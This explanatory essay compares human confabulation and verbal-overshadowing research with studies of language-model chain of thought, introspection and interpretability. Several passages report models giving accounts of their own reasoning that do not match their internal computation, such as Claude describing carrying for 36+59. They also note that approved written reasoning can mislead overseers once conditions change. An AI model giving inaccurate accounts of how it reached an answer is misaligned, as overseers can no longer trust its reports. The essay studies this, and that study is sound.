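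Holdstock, Dalton and colleagues (2022), in *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses*, showed 2,000 people a video of a man stealing a handbag from a parked car. After 20 minutes of anagrams, half of the people described him and half listed capital cities. They then saw a line-up of six faces, and half of the line-ups left out the culprit. The table gives the percentage who picked the culprit when he was in the line-up, and the estimated chance of picking any particular innocent man when he was not.

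| | Picked the culprit, no description | Picked the culprit after describing him | Picked a given innocent man, no description | Picked a given innocent man after describing the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 30 | 60.4% | 44.0% | 5.6% | 3.1% |
| Aged 60 and over | 36.8% | 20.0% | 6.1% | 3.6% |

People who wrote a description picked fewer culprits, but also fewer innocent men. Holdstock and colleagues used both figures and people's confidence to measure how well people could tell the guilty from the innocent. In both age groups, this ability was lower after a description, but the differences could have been due to chance. The researchers concluded that describing the man had mainly made people more reluctant to choose.

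An earlier team used the same method with the original robbery video and found that people did become worse at telling the robber from other men when they described him after a 20-minute wait. Their late descriptions contained fewer details that set him apart and more that fitted everyone in the line-up. Both teams found that describing a person lowers the number of correct picks, but they disagree about whether it makes people worse at recognising that person.

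### Jam and sudden solutions

In *Thinking too much* (1991), Schooler and Timothy Wilson, who had worked with Nisbett on the stocking study, asked 49 students to judge several brands of strawberry jam. Some of the students first analysed why they liked or disliked each one. These students agreed less with expert ratings of the jams than the students who simply tasted them. According to JoVE's online teaching article *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, the researchers thought that looking for reasons had drawn the students' attention to features that stood out but didn't matter.

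The shoppers in the stocking study gave their reasons after choosing, so a mistaken reason could not affect the choice. But a student who looks for reasons before she rates a jam may notice that it is lumpy, decide that this is why she dislikes it, and mark it down, although she would have enjoyed it on toast. Even if her explanation was wrong when she thought of it, it then affects her rating.

The study was small, and experts are a debatable standard for taste, because a student who disagrees with them about jam may just like different jam. Police line-ups are easier to score, because a witness's identification is either right or wrong.

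Schooler and two colleagues reported in 1993 that talking can also interfere with problem solving. They used insight problems, such as Maier's two-cord puzzle, which people tend to solve suddenly rather than by working through steps. People who said their thoughts aloud solved fewer of these problems, but they did just as well as others on problems that call for step-by-step reasoning. The near-zero average effect that Fox and colleagues found for thinking aloud could hide harm to this one kind of problem. On Ericsson and Simon's view, it would matter whether the instructions had led people to explain themselves.

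### Why describing a face might hurt

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler first suggested the recoding explanation, that people confuse their memory of the face with their memory of the words. "Thin face, short dark hair" is a much poorer record than the face, and it may fit every man in the line-up.

*Why do words hurt?* (Chin and Schooler, 2008) reviews evidence that putting a thought into words can make it worse. In one experiment, people tasted a wine, either described it or did something else, and then tried to recognise it among others. Describing the wine worsened recognition in people who drank wine but had no training, who could presumably taste more than they could say. It didn't worsen recognition in trained experts, who have the vocabulary for it, or in people who didn't drink wine, who notice little that they can't put into words.

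Those people had not been randomly assigned to their drinking habits, so the researchers then trained volunteers to recognise mushrooms, some by looking at them and others by learning facts and concepts about them. Describing a mushroom mostly harmed recognition in the first group and helped it in the second.

Other findings are hard to explain by recoding. If poor descriptions impaired recognition, people who wrote better ones should recognise faces better, but in many studies they didn't. Describing one face can also make people worse at recognising a different one. In one experiment, people who saw 13 faces and described only the last became worse at recognising the other 12 too, although they had written nothing about those faces that could have replaced their memory of them.

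Schooler later proposed that describing something changes how people process what they see next. People recognise faces largely as wholes, whereas a description lists the parts, such as the nose and the hair. A witness who has spent five minutes listing parts may keep looking for them when she sees the line-up. *Verbalization Produces a Transfer Inappropriate Processing Shift* (Schooler, 2002) includes among its evidence the finding that describing one face can also make people worse at recognising faces they never described.

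One experiment produced a similar effect without asking people to describe the robber. After the robbery video, people looked at large letters made up of smaller ones, such as an S made of small Js. Those who named the small letters were worse at picking out the robber than people who had read an unrelated text, and those who named the large letters were better. A shift in attention from whole faces to details would also explain why the effect can weaken after a delay, or after people listen to music or work on a maze, since they may go back to looking at whole faces.

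Even so, Chin and Schooler noted in 2008 that surprisingly few researchers had tried to measure the shift. They also admitted that the shift can't easily explain why naming a picture while learning it makes people worse at rotating it in their minds later. They expected different mechanisms to be at work in different situations.

The two explanations differ on whether someone who reads the description could predict the mistake. If recoding is right, the description may reveal it. A detective who reads "short dark hair" and sees eight men with short dark hair can guess that the witness will struggle. If the shift is right, the damage comes from the act of describing, and even a perfect description would give the detective no warning.

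### Six tasks for language models

*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) used this research to look for tasks where a chain of thought makes language models perform worse. Written reasoning helps models most with mathematics and symbolic logic, and developers had begun to make it the default. People knew it sometimes lowered scores, but nobody had found a pattern in the failures.

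The researchers chose six kinds of task on which people do worse when they talk or deliberate. They tested models on each, with and without written reasoning before the answer. The table shows the three models that did all six tasks, with the score for direct answers followed by the score with a chain of thought. The scores for the contradictions come from the largest of three sets of sentences, and the scores for the flats come from the middle of three levels of difficulty.

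| Task | Measure | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a pattern of letters | Correct | 87.5% → 64.4% | 65.9% → 67.7% | 70.7% → 62.7% |
| Matching a face | Correct | 64.0% → 51.2% | 97.8% → 94.8% | 44.0% → 29.6% |
| Learning labels with exceptions | Rounds needed (fewer is better) | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 | 2.4 → 5.5 |
| Spotting a contradiction | Correct | 53.2% → 93.9% | 65.2% → 67.5% | 62.7% → 58.8% |
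| Tilting cups | Correct | 38% → 40% | 42% → 38% | 42% → 38% |
| Choosing a flat | Correct | 57% → 56% | 62% → 72% | 57% → 58% |

In the first task, a hidden set of rules generated strings of letters. The model saw 15 examples and judged whether a new string followed the same rules, so guessing would be right half the time. People can learn to do this without being able to say how, and they do worse when asked to put the pattern into words. Chain of thought lowered the scores of seven of the eight models that Liu and colleagues could test with and without it, though some fell by only about two points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no reliable change.

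The face task copied the 1990 experiment. A model saw a computer-generated face and had to find the same person among five candidates. All five matched the first face in race, gender, age group, eye colour, and the length, colour and type of hair, so describing those features could not help. All six models scored lower with a chain of thought, five of them reliably. Even without a chain of thought, two of the six scored below the 20% expected from guessing, often because they answered that every picture showed the same person.

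In the third task, the model had to learn which of two labels went with each of ten vehicles. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten, and the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. The model went through the list repeatedly, with feedback after each guess, until it got every label right or had done 15 rounds. People who try to explain the labels tend to look for a simple rule and get the exceptions wrong. When GPT-4o answered directly, it had every label right by the second or third round. With a chain of thought, it still got only about eight of the ten right after 15 rounds. Its accuracy recovered when the prompt firmly told it to match licence plates.

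### Where models and people diverged

Liu and colleagues suggest that the first three tasks are hard for anyone to do in words. Language is poor at capturing small differences between faces or the structure of a complicated pattern, and people who explain things tend to favour simple rules. Models learn from human language, so they may share these limits. On the other three tasks, people seem to do badly for reasons that don't apply to models.

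In the contradiction task, the model read two sentences, such as "If it rains, the match is always cancelled" and "It rained, but the match wasn't cancelled", and judged whether both could be true. People with no training in logic get worse at this if they first have to explain how both could be true. GPT-4o improved by about 40 points when it reasoned in writing, perhaps because its training data included many logic problems. Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were among the best when answering directly, lost a few points on most of the sets when reasoning in writing.

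In the cup task, participants judge how much water to put in an empty cup so that it reaches the rim at the same angle as the water in another cup when both are tilted. People do better if they imagine tilting the cups than if they reason in words. A model has never held a cup, so it probably has no sense of movement for words to disrupt. The five models tested scored between 31% and 42% whether or not they reasoned in writing, and the differences were not reliable.

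In the original version of the flat task, people saw 48 statements about four flats, each statement for four seconds. Those who were then distracted chose better than those who deliberated, probably because people can't hold that many facts in mind while weighing them. Liu and colleagues gave the models more than six times as many statements, but a model can look back at all of them as it writes. Chain of thought mostly helped. On the easiest choices, it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 81% to 95%. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, did much worse with it, mainly because it often failed to give an answer after deliberating.

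These explanations are plausible, but the study doesn't test them separately. Liu and colleagues had to adapt every task for the models, and they accept that this may have caused some of the differences. A model with a limited memory, for example, might deliberate as badly about flats as people do.

Liu and colleagues tested whether human failures predict model failures better than chance. They drew 100,000 random samples from 378 comparisons between direct answers and chain of thought that another team had collected. Each sample was as large as their own set of 50 results, and none showed as large an average fall in performance. Psychology had helped them find tasks where chain of thought makes models worse, although on three of the six tasks the models did not show the human pattern.

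### What the scores leave open about newer models

All these models date from 2024 or earlier and have since been replaced, so their scores don't show what current models can do. Only one of them, OpenAI's o1-preview, was a reasoning model. It scored 57.7% on a sample of the letter patterns, against 94.0% for GPT-4o answering directly. The study's headline figure, a fall of 36.3 points, is the gap between these two models, because Liu and colleagues had no way to stop o1-preview from reasoning. GPT-4o itself scored 62.5% with a chain of thought, so reasoning probably accounts for most of the gap. On a small sample of the contradictions, where writing helped, o1-preview scored 86.5%.

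A similar experiment on a newer reasoning model would face the same difficulty if researchers can't turn its reasoning off. If they can, they would still need to check that nothing else differs between the two settings.

A more recent study may help explain why words might interfere with pictures. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, tested six models that handle both images and text on cases where the two disagreed. The models took some account of which was more reliable, but not enough, and many answers simply copied the text. A model that has just written "a man with short brown hair" might likewise rely on its own words and neglect the photograph.

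Xie and Alanwar cite the experiments on describing faces as evidence that language compresses what people perceive and loses detail. They conclude that a model should use language to communicate with the outside world but not to represent things internally. They acknowledge that this would make the model harder to audit.

### The same fall from different causes

Liu and colleagues use the human findings to predict where models will fail. They don't claim that models and people think alike, and the predictions can be right even if the failures have different causes.

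On the face task, people and models may do worse for different reasons. In the experiment by Holdstock and colleagues, describing the culprit seems to have made people reluctant to pick anyone. The models had to choose one of five faces, so reluctance probably doesn't explain their lower scores. The witnesses also had to remember a face from a video they had seen at least 20 minutes earlier, while the models chose without a delay and could still use the first picture.

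An experimenter could narrow down the cause by asking a model to describe a car, or an unrelated face, before it does the matching. If its accuracy fell as much as it did after describing the right face, a poor description of that face could not be to blame. Psychologists have used this kind of test on people to challenge the recoding explanation.

The vehicle task is better evidence of a shared cause, because the models made a similar kind of mistake as well as scoring lower. Anyone who follows the simple rule will label eight in ten vehicles correctly, and GPT-4o got stuck at exactly that level. People and models may still follow the rule for different reasons.

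GPT-4o's accuracy on the letter patterns fell from 87.5% to 64.4% when it wrote out a chain of thought, so writing changes the computation. If the text only recorded what the model would have done anyway, accuracy would have stayed near 87.5%. The text is therefore a poor guide to how the model judges a string when it answers immediately.

Written reasoning that lowers a model's score may still accurately describe a bad method. GPT-4o, for example, may have written that all the red vehicles belonged in one group and then sorted them that way. The score also can't show whether the meaning of the words lowered it or whether any extra text would have done the same. Experiments that edit the chain of thought could test this. Even on the cups, where the scores barely changed, a model may have got different problems right with and without written reasoning.

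Written reasoning can mislead someone overseeing a model if they read it under one condition and rely on it under another. If a model always reasons in writing, the text at least comes from the same run as the answer. But if a developer checks the written reasoning during testing and then turns it off to save money, the model may get better or worse at its task, and the reasoning the developer approved may have little to do with how the model now reaches its answers.

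## Models asked to explain an answer they have already given

When a model answers first and explains itself afterwards, the explanation comes too late to affect the answer and can at most describe how the model reached it. The same was true of the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings by praising the weave, so this is the closest match in language models to the confabulation experiments. Researchers have also found that models use hints placed in questions without mentioning them, but those models reasoned in writing before they answered, so the written reasoning could have helped produce the answer.

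A model's explanation is also easier to check than a shopper's. Nisbett and Wilson had to infer the causes of people's choices from differences between groups. Researchers can record a language model's hidden states as it produces a single answer, and can sometimes work out how it reached that answer.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, when it completed "36+59=". The model wrote 95 with no working, so it had to do the whole calculation in its hidden states.

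The network ran two paths at the same time. One estimated the size of the sum. Parts of the network that respond to numbers near 36 and near 60 activated another part that represents a sum near 92. The other path used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ended in 5. Like many people, the model has memorised the sums of single digits, so this step works like looking up an entry in a table.

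Neither path is enough alone, because a sum near 92 could be 91 or 94, and a sum ending in 5 could be 15 or 85. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The model doesn't need to carry a digit, because the rough estimate already puts the answer in the nineties.

The researchers then asked the model for the sum, told it to answer in one word, and asked how it had got the answer. It replied, "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens". They traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation too, and found the same two paths and no sign of the method it had described.

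Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition differently from how it learned to add. It learned to explain by imitating the explanations in its training text, where people presumably describe carrying far more often than any other method. It learned to add as training adjusted its internal connections to make its predictions more accurate, which did not require it to use the textbook method.

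### How the researchers found the two paths

A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so recording neurons one by one explains little. In the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a replacement model, which approximates the original using units called features that are easier to interpret. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and only a few are active at any moment.

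The researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. For addition, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted how strongly each feature activated. In these plots, a feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, since 2+90, 50+42 and 90+2 all lie on one line. A feature for last digits of 6 and 9 appears as a regular grid of dots.

They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer, and drew the result as a graph. They removed the minor connections and grouped similar features by hand. The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change a feature in the original and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

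One such test involved the last-digit path. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the feature for 6 and 9 also became active in text that contained no sums, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, which gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. They expected this change because 9 and 9 make 18, which ends in 8.

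The method can miss a lot. The replacement model copies the original imperfectly, and the graph includes the difference as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The graph also does not explain the original model's pattern of attention, which the method takes as given. The researchers say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. In principle, the part of the computation that the graph for 36+59 leaves unexplained could include a weak carrying process. The model's explanation would then be badly incomplete but not entirely invented.

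### Whether the explanation was a confabulation

Claude explained the sum the way Nisbett and Wilson would have predicted a person would. It gave the method that almost anyone would name, including an observer who knew nothing about its hidden states. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who study consciousness, liken the case to choice blindness in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, but add that there is still little evidence of such a gap between explanation and actual process in models.

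People, however, tend to be right about how they did a sum. On Ericsson and Simon's theory, someone who adds 36 and 59 by carrying could report the carried 1, but not how she knows that 6 and 9 make 15. The model did the whole sum the way she adds 6 and 9, quickly and without writing anything down. A person would make the equivalent mistake if she saw the answer at once and then described steps she hadn't taken.

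Teachers also ask "How did you get that?" when they want a pupil to show the working. A pupil who had recognised the answer might write out the carrying because the teacher expected it, without being mistaken about how she got the answer. The model may likewise have given the explanation that usually follows that question. Lindsey and colleagues showed that the explanation was wrong, but they had no evidence about whether anything in the model represented the explanation as true, so calling it a confabulation is an interpretation.

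It is also a single example from one small model, so it doesn't show how often such explanations are wrong.

### What a genuine report would need

If the model had added by carrying, its explanation would have been true, but it might have given the same explanation whatever method it used. In 2025, Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan compared models' hidden monologues to people's self-reports. They proposed counting a model's report as introspection only if the state it describes helped cause the report, which rules out explanations that are true only by chance.

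Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, includes a similar requirement called grounding, which means that the model's report would have been different if the state it describes had been different. A model fails this requirement if it correctly describes itself as a transformer only because training taught it to write that, without checking its own structure.

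Lindsey also requires that the report be accurate and that the influence on it be internal. A model that infers from its own odd sentences that something is wrong with it has only done what any reader could do. Finally, the model must register the state in some way before putting it into words. Suppose researchers push a model towards the word "love" while asking what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" because that is a natural way to answer, then add "love" because the push has made that word more likely, without first registering the state. Lindsey accepts that his experiments provide only indirect evidence on this last requirement.

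### Predicting one's own behaviour

Morris and colleagues measured privileged access in people by comparing each person with an observer who had seen the same choices. Binder and co-authors gave language models a similar test in 2024. One model predicted its own behaviour, and a second model, trained on the first one's behaviour, also predicted what the first would do.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) reported in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that models predicted their own behavior better than the equally informed outsiders did. But the researchers had trained the models to make such predictions. Binder's team also pointed out that a model might be simulating its own response. A man asked whether he would laugh at a joke can listen to it and notice whether he laughs. This gives him an advantage over everyone else, but he may have no idea why the joke is funny. Similarly, a model could correctly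 predict that it would answer 95 and still describe the wrong method.

Plunkett and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the study of people choosing homes. They trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features in a decision task, then asked the models what the weights were. The models reported them accurately, and the researchers had taken care that the models couldn't infer the weights from the questions. But Singh and colleagues, like Plunkett's team, note that the training may have stored facts about the weights that a model could recite without observing itself make any decision.

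Other teams have asked models to predict measurements of their own hidden states. Ji-An and colleagues showed a model sentences about everyday actions, some of them unethical, and labelled each sentence by a measurement of the model's hidden states. The model then had to predict the labels of new sentences. It did well, and they took this as evidence of introspection.

Singh and colleagues show that the labels could be guessed from the sentences. When they broke the link between the labels and the meaning of the sentences, the model was barely more accurate than if it had always given the most common label. In another version of the task, a simple classifier given only the input, before the network had processed it, did as well as the model or better.

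The same problem appeared in a study of how models handle a false claim in the prompt, such as that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to choose one of three categories to report how strongly it held to the fact it had learned. Llama 3 70B chose correctly 46% of the time, while a classifier that saw only the two key words, such as "France" and "Rome", chose correctly 50% of the time. The model's score is therefore not evidence that it had special knowledge of itself.

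### Adding a concept to the hidden states

Lindsey's main experiment avoids this problem, because the state that the model has to report does not come from its input. The researcher first makes a vector for a concept such as dust. He records the model's hidden state when someone asks it to talk about dust, and subtracts the average hidden state for many other words. He then adds the result to the model's hidden states while it does something else:

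$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the original hidden state at one layer, $v$ is the vector for the concept, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. This technique is called concept injection.

Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. He used 50 randomly chosen words as the concepts to inject. To succeed, the model had to report noticing an injected thought before mentioning the word, name the concept correctly, and write coherently. Another model judged the answers.

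Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the production models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials, though the true rate could still be up to about 3%. Some versions trained to avoid refusals often gave false alarms. The base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, did no better than their false alarms would explain.

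When Opus 4.1 failed, it usually did so by denying that it noticed anything. After an injection of "ocean", it wrote that it detected no injected thought, and then that the ocean remained calm. At high injection strengths, models lost track of the question and wrote about the concept instead. Opus 4.1 also did much worse without the explanation. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, an injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

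To check whether the injection had just made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey asked it unrelated questions to which the right answer was no. Injections at the same strength didn't produce more yeses. The model might also have claimed a detection to get a chance to mention the word, so Lindsey told it to talk about a concept of its choice if it noticed nothing. It could then mention the word either way, yet it still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

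Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 normally said the word was an accident. But if Lindsey also injected the vector for bread into the hidden states from before the answer, the model accepted the word as intentional. This suggests that it was checking the word against those earlier hidden states. The people in the photograph experiment often failed to make such a check and explained a choice they had never made. The model also accepted a choice it hadn't made, but only because Lindsey had changed the hidden states it was checking against.

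### What the critics tested

Lindsey compared runs with and without an injection. Singh and colleagues point out that an injection also makes the model's state unusual. A model that can only tell that something is odd would therefore score as well as one that can tell that somebody has altered its hidden states.

To separate these possibilities, Singh and colleagues added a third condition, in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, without anyone directly altering the hidden states. Four open-weight models often reported an injection anyway, even after clear instructions about the difference. The team couldn't run the test on Claude because only Anthropic has access to its hidden states.

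They accept that an injection test meets their requirement of privileged access. But they also require the model to represent something about its own states, and they don't think a correct report can show that it does. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state grew too large could be reliable without monitoring itself in any richer sense. Lindsey claims only a limited, unreliable ability and says the mechanism may be shallow, so part of the disagreement is about how much the word "introspection" should imply.

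If a model reports that something is unusual, the report probably meets Comsa and Shanahan's criterion, because the unusual state probably caused it. If the model reports that somebody injected a thought, but would have reported the same after a strange prompt, the injection wasn't needed to produce the report. Naming the concept is harder to explain away, because detecting that something is unusual would not reveal which of 50 words Lindsey had chosen. But Lederman and Mahowald (2026), whom Singh and colleagues cite, argue that models can detect an anomaly without being able to identify the concept.

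In Ferrara (2026), *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, eight open-weight models did about as well as guessing at detecting changes to their own computation. Ferrara altered one part of the computation, such as a hidden state or a single attention component, in some runs and nothing in matched runs. In both, he asked the model whether anything had changed. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen altered run gets a stronger report of a change than a randomly chosen unaltered one, so guessing gives 0.5. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the models scored 0.5007.

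The hidden states still contained the information. In the two models Ferrara tested, a simple classifier reading those states told altered runs from unaltered ones 95.8% and 75.0% of the time. A model trained to report this kind of change got all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs right. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, always gave the same answer to the question but was less confident when Ferrara had altered something.

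Ferrara's models are small, with at most 15 billion parameters, so the result doesn't contradict Lindsey's 20%, but it does show that not all language models have the ability. The model is also a poor match for the split-brain patient P.S., whose surgery had stopped information about the snow from reaching the half of his brain that spoke. A little training made the model's reports accurate, so its hidden states can influence its words in the right way, but it had apparently never learned to use them for this.

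### Which hidden states a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and others at Anthropic studied which parts of a hidden state a model can report. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to say, now or later. The researchers measured how a small change in the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the last layer's hidden state at the same position and at later positions $t'$. They averaged this over 1,000 texts:

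$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying a hidden state by $J_\ell$, and then by the matrix that normally turns the last hidden state into scores for words, gives a ranked list of words. Averaging over texts helps pick out the states that tend to make a word available in general, because a state may lead to a word in one text only by coincidence.

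The researchers call the part of a hidden state that a few of these word directions can account for the *J-space*. It explains at most 10% of the variation in the hidden states. When they asked the model to think of a sport and name it, "soccer" appeared in the J-space just before the answer. Replacing it with "rugby" made the model say rugby.

To test whether the rest of the hidden state could also determine what the model reported, the researchers split the model's representation of each concept into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variation. Swapping it for that of another concept put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. Even that small effect disappeared when they kept the concept from re-entering the J-space, so the model's reports depended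 almost entirely on a small part of what it represented.

The same information can guide a model's behaviour without going through the J-space. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. In another, the model read text broken into lines of equal width, and they replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties.

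| What the model had to do | Normal result | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the Spanish passage | Spanish | Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts it | Yes | Yes |
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the text and break the line | Correct width | Same width |
| Say how long a line is | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |

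The model could name the wrong language and still write fluent Spanish. This is a cleaner version of what Nisbett and Wilson described, because the experimenters could change the report without changing the behaviour. In the line-length experiment, no number appeared in the J-space while the model was only continuing the text. Once the question required the number, it appeared there, and the model usually answered correctly. If someone asks in advance, a model may therefore be able to report information that it normally uses but cannot report.

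The lens often showed intermediate results too. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5. A model with access to these results could correctly report that it had reached 21, but they don't show how it added 4 and 17. Nisbett and Wilson made a similar distinction about the professor who pictured monkeys.

The lens doesn't show whether Claude's two paths for 36+59 lie outside the J-space. On other questions, swapping small numbers often failed to change the model's answers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or that the representation it uses to compute with a number may not match the direction for the number word.

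A report that draws on the J-space can also be partly false and partly accurate. The researchers started the model's reply with a claim that it had detected an injected thought, and the model's most likely next word was "elephant". The claim was false because nobody had injected an elephant, but the word seems to have come from the model's own hidden state, since it was already in the J-space while the model was reading the question.

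### The comparison with a global workspace

The study's title refers to global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness. In this theory, specialised brain processes, such as those that recognise faces or keep a person upright, mostly work separately and without awareness. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can access. The person can then talk about it, keep it in mind and reason with it.

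Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space does several of the same jobs. It supports reports and also responds to instructions. When they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the J-space. Many later parts of the network can use the same entry, so replacing "France" with "China" there could change the capital, the language and the continent that the model gave.

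The researchers also suppressed the strongest J-space entries across a wide band of layers. The model could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions that needed an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero. On school mathematics problems, its accuracy fell much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. The researchers think the written steps did some of the work that the J-space would otherwise have done, which would make those steps part of how the model reached its answers.

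The researchers don't claim that the model has the full architecture of the human workspace, and they take no position on whether it has subjective experience. They found no separate input processes like those in workspace theory. In the brain, signals circulate between regions and can keep a thought active, while a transformer's forward pass runs through the layers once.

Information is also thought to enter the human workspace abruptly, and there is partial evidence that the same happens in models. When a model was given a blend of two country names, its early layers tracked the mixture, while its middle layers settled on one or the other. The J-space could hold about 25 active words, but far fewer separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time.

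Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces Dehaene and Naccache as co-developers of the brain theory that inspired much of this work. They call the discovery of the J-space a landmark. Under their theory, being conscious of information is simply having it in such a workspace. Anthropic and the neuroscientists both had an interest in finding a match, and the neuroscientists discussed the experiments with Lindsey while the study was still changing. But they warn against drawing close parallels with the human mind, because a model has no body or lasting memory of its own experiences, and its sense of self is different.

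The J-space consists of directions tied to words, whereas people are also conscious of images, sounds and movements, and some of Hurlburt's participants reported definite thoughts without words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that words may dominate in a model because text is nearly all it reads and all it can produce. But their lens can only find concepts that match a single token in the vocabulary, so it would find a verbal workspace even if the model also had a wordless one. They suspect that the lens misses some of the model's workspace.

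## Reasoning text written before the answer

Claude explained how it had added 36 and 59 only after giving the answer, so the explanation could not have affected it. A chain of thought is written before the answer, and its tokens become input to later forward passes, so the model can use a number from its reasoning as readily as one from the question.

A model asked for the last two digits of 123 × 456 + 789 − 35 can write 56,088, then 56,877, then 56,842, and read off 42. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used problems like this to find out when models need their written reasoning. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* describes the text as a scratchpad for remembering and planning, and warns against treating it as a narrative of how the model reasoned.

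### When a model needs the text

A model can solve some problems in a single forward pass, and any working it writes out for them may have no effect on the answer. Other problems need more dependent steps than fit into one pass, so the model has to keep the intermediate results in the text.

METR separated these cases by telling a model to answer 100 variations of a problem without reasoning first. If the model was right at least 99% of the time, METR classed the problem as trivial for it. If the model was right 1% of the time or less, METR concluded that it needed the written reasoning. Many problems fall in between, and METR calls the measure very rough.

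Most adults know 6 × 7 at once but need several steps to multiply 17 by 45. Someone who forgets an intermediate result, such as 7 × 45 = 315, has to work it out again, whereas a result that a model has written down stays unchanged in its input. Researchers can test whether a model needs its written reasoning by removing or changing it, much as psychologists block people's silent rehearsal.

### Cutting short, corrupting and replacing the text

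Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, edited the reasoning of a model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. The model had answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions, usually after three to six sentences of reasoning. The researchers changed the text in four ways:

- They cut it off after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer.
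- They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- They replaced all of it with rows of dots.
- They had a language model reword it without seeing the question.

In one question, 30% of an imaginary population owned a television, and 24% of those owners had at least four. The model had correctly worked out that 24% of 30% is 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its working to 20%, the model continued from the mistake and got 6%. The options didn't include 6%, and the model chose 4.67%. Similarly, the woman who mutters "two hundred and thirty" while multiplying 47 by 6 carries her mistake into the rest of the calculation.

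The table shows five of the eight sets. The last two columns score how much the answer depended on the text. A score of 0 would mean that the edit never changed the answer, wherever in the text it was made.

| Questions | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Effect of cutting the text short | Effect of adding a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
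| Logic from a civil service exam | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Completing a passage | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Elementary science | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Easy school science | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The full reasoning changed the model's answer to more than 60% of the algebra problems, but to fewer than 10% of the questions in the three science sets. The model could already answer most of the science questions without reasoning. On the logic questions, the reasoning changed many answers but hardly improved the score.

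Rows of dots didn't raise the scores, which suggests that the model wasn't just benefiting from extra forward passes. Barez and colleagues describe later experiments in which filler did help, particularly after training designed for it. Rewording the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, so the model probably wasn't relying on a code hidden in its choice of words.

Lanham and colleagues also found that on seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the largest model did. On addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, larger models and easier sums both made it more likely that the answer would be the same with and without written reasoning. A later model may therefore solve in a single pass a problem that an earlier model could solve only by writing out its reasoning. Today's models are much more capable than these, so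 we can't tell from the 2023 results which problems still need written reasoning.

An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret, because the model may have ignored the text or may have corrected the mistake. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that writes 16 for the third side of a triangle and later uses the correct length, 13, in a sum without mentioning the error. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) deals with part of this problem by deleting everything after the corrupted step, so the model has no later steps in which to correct it.

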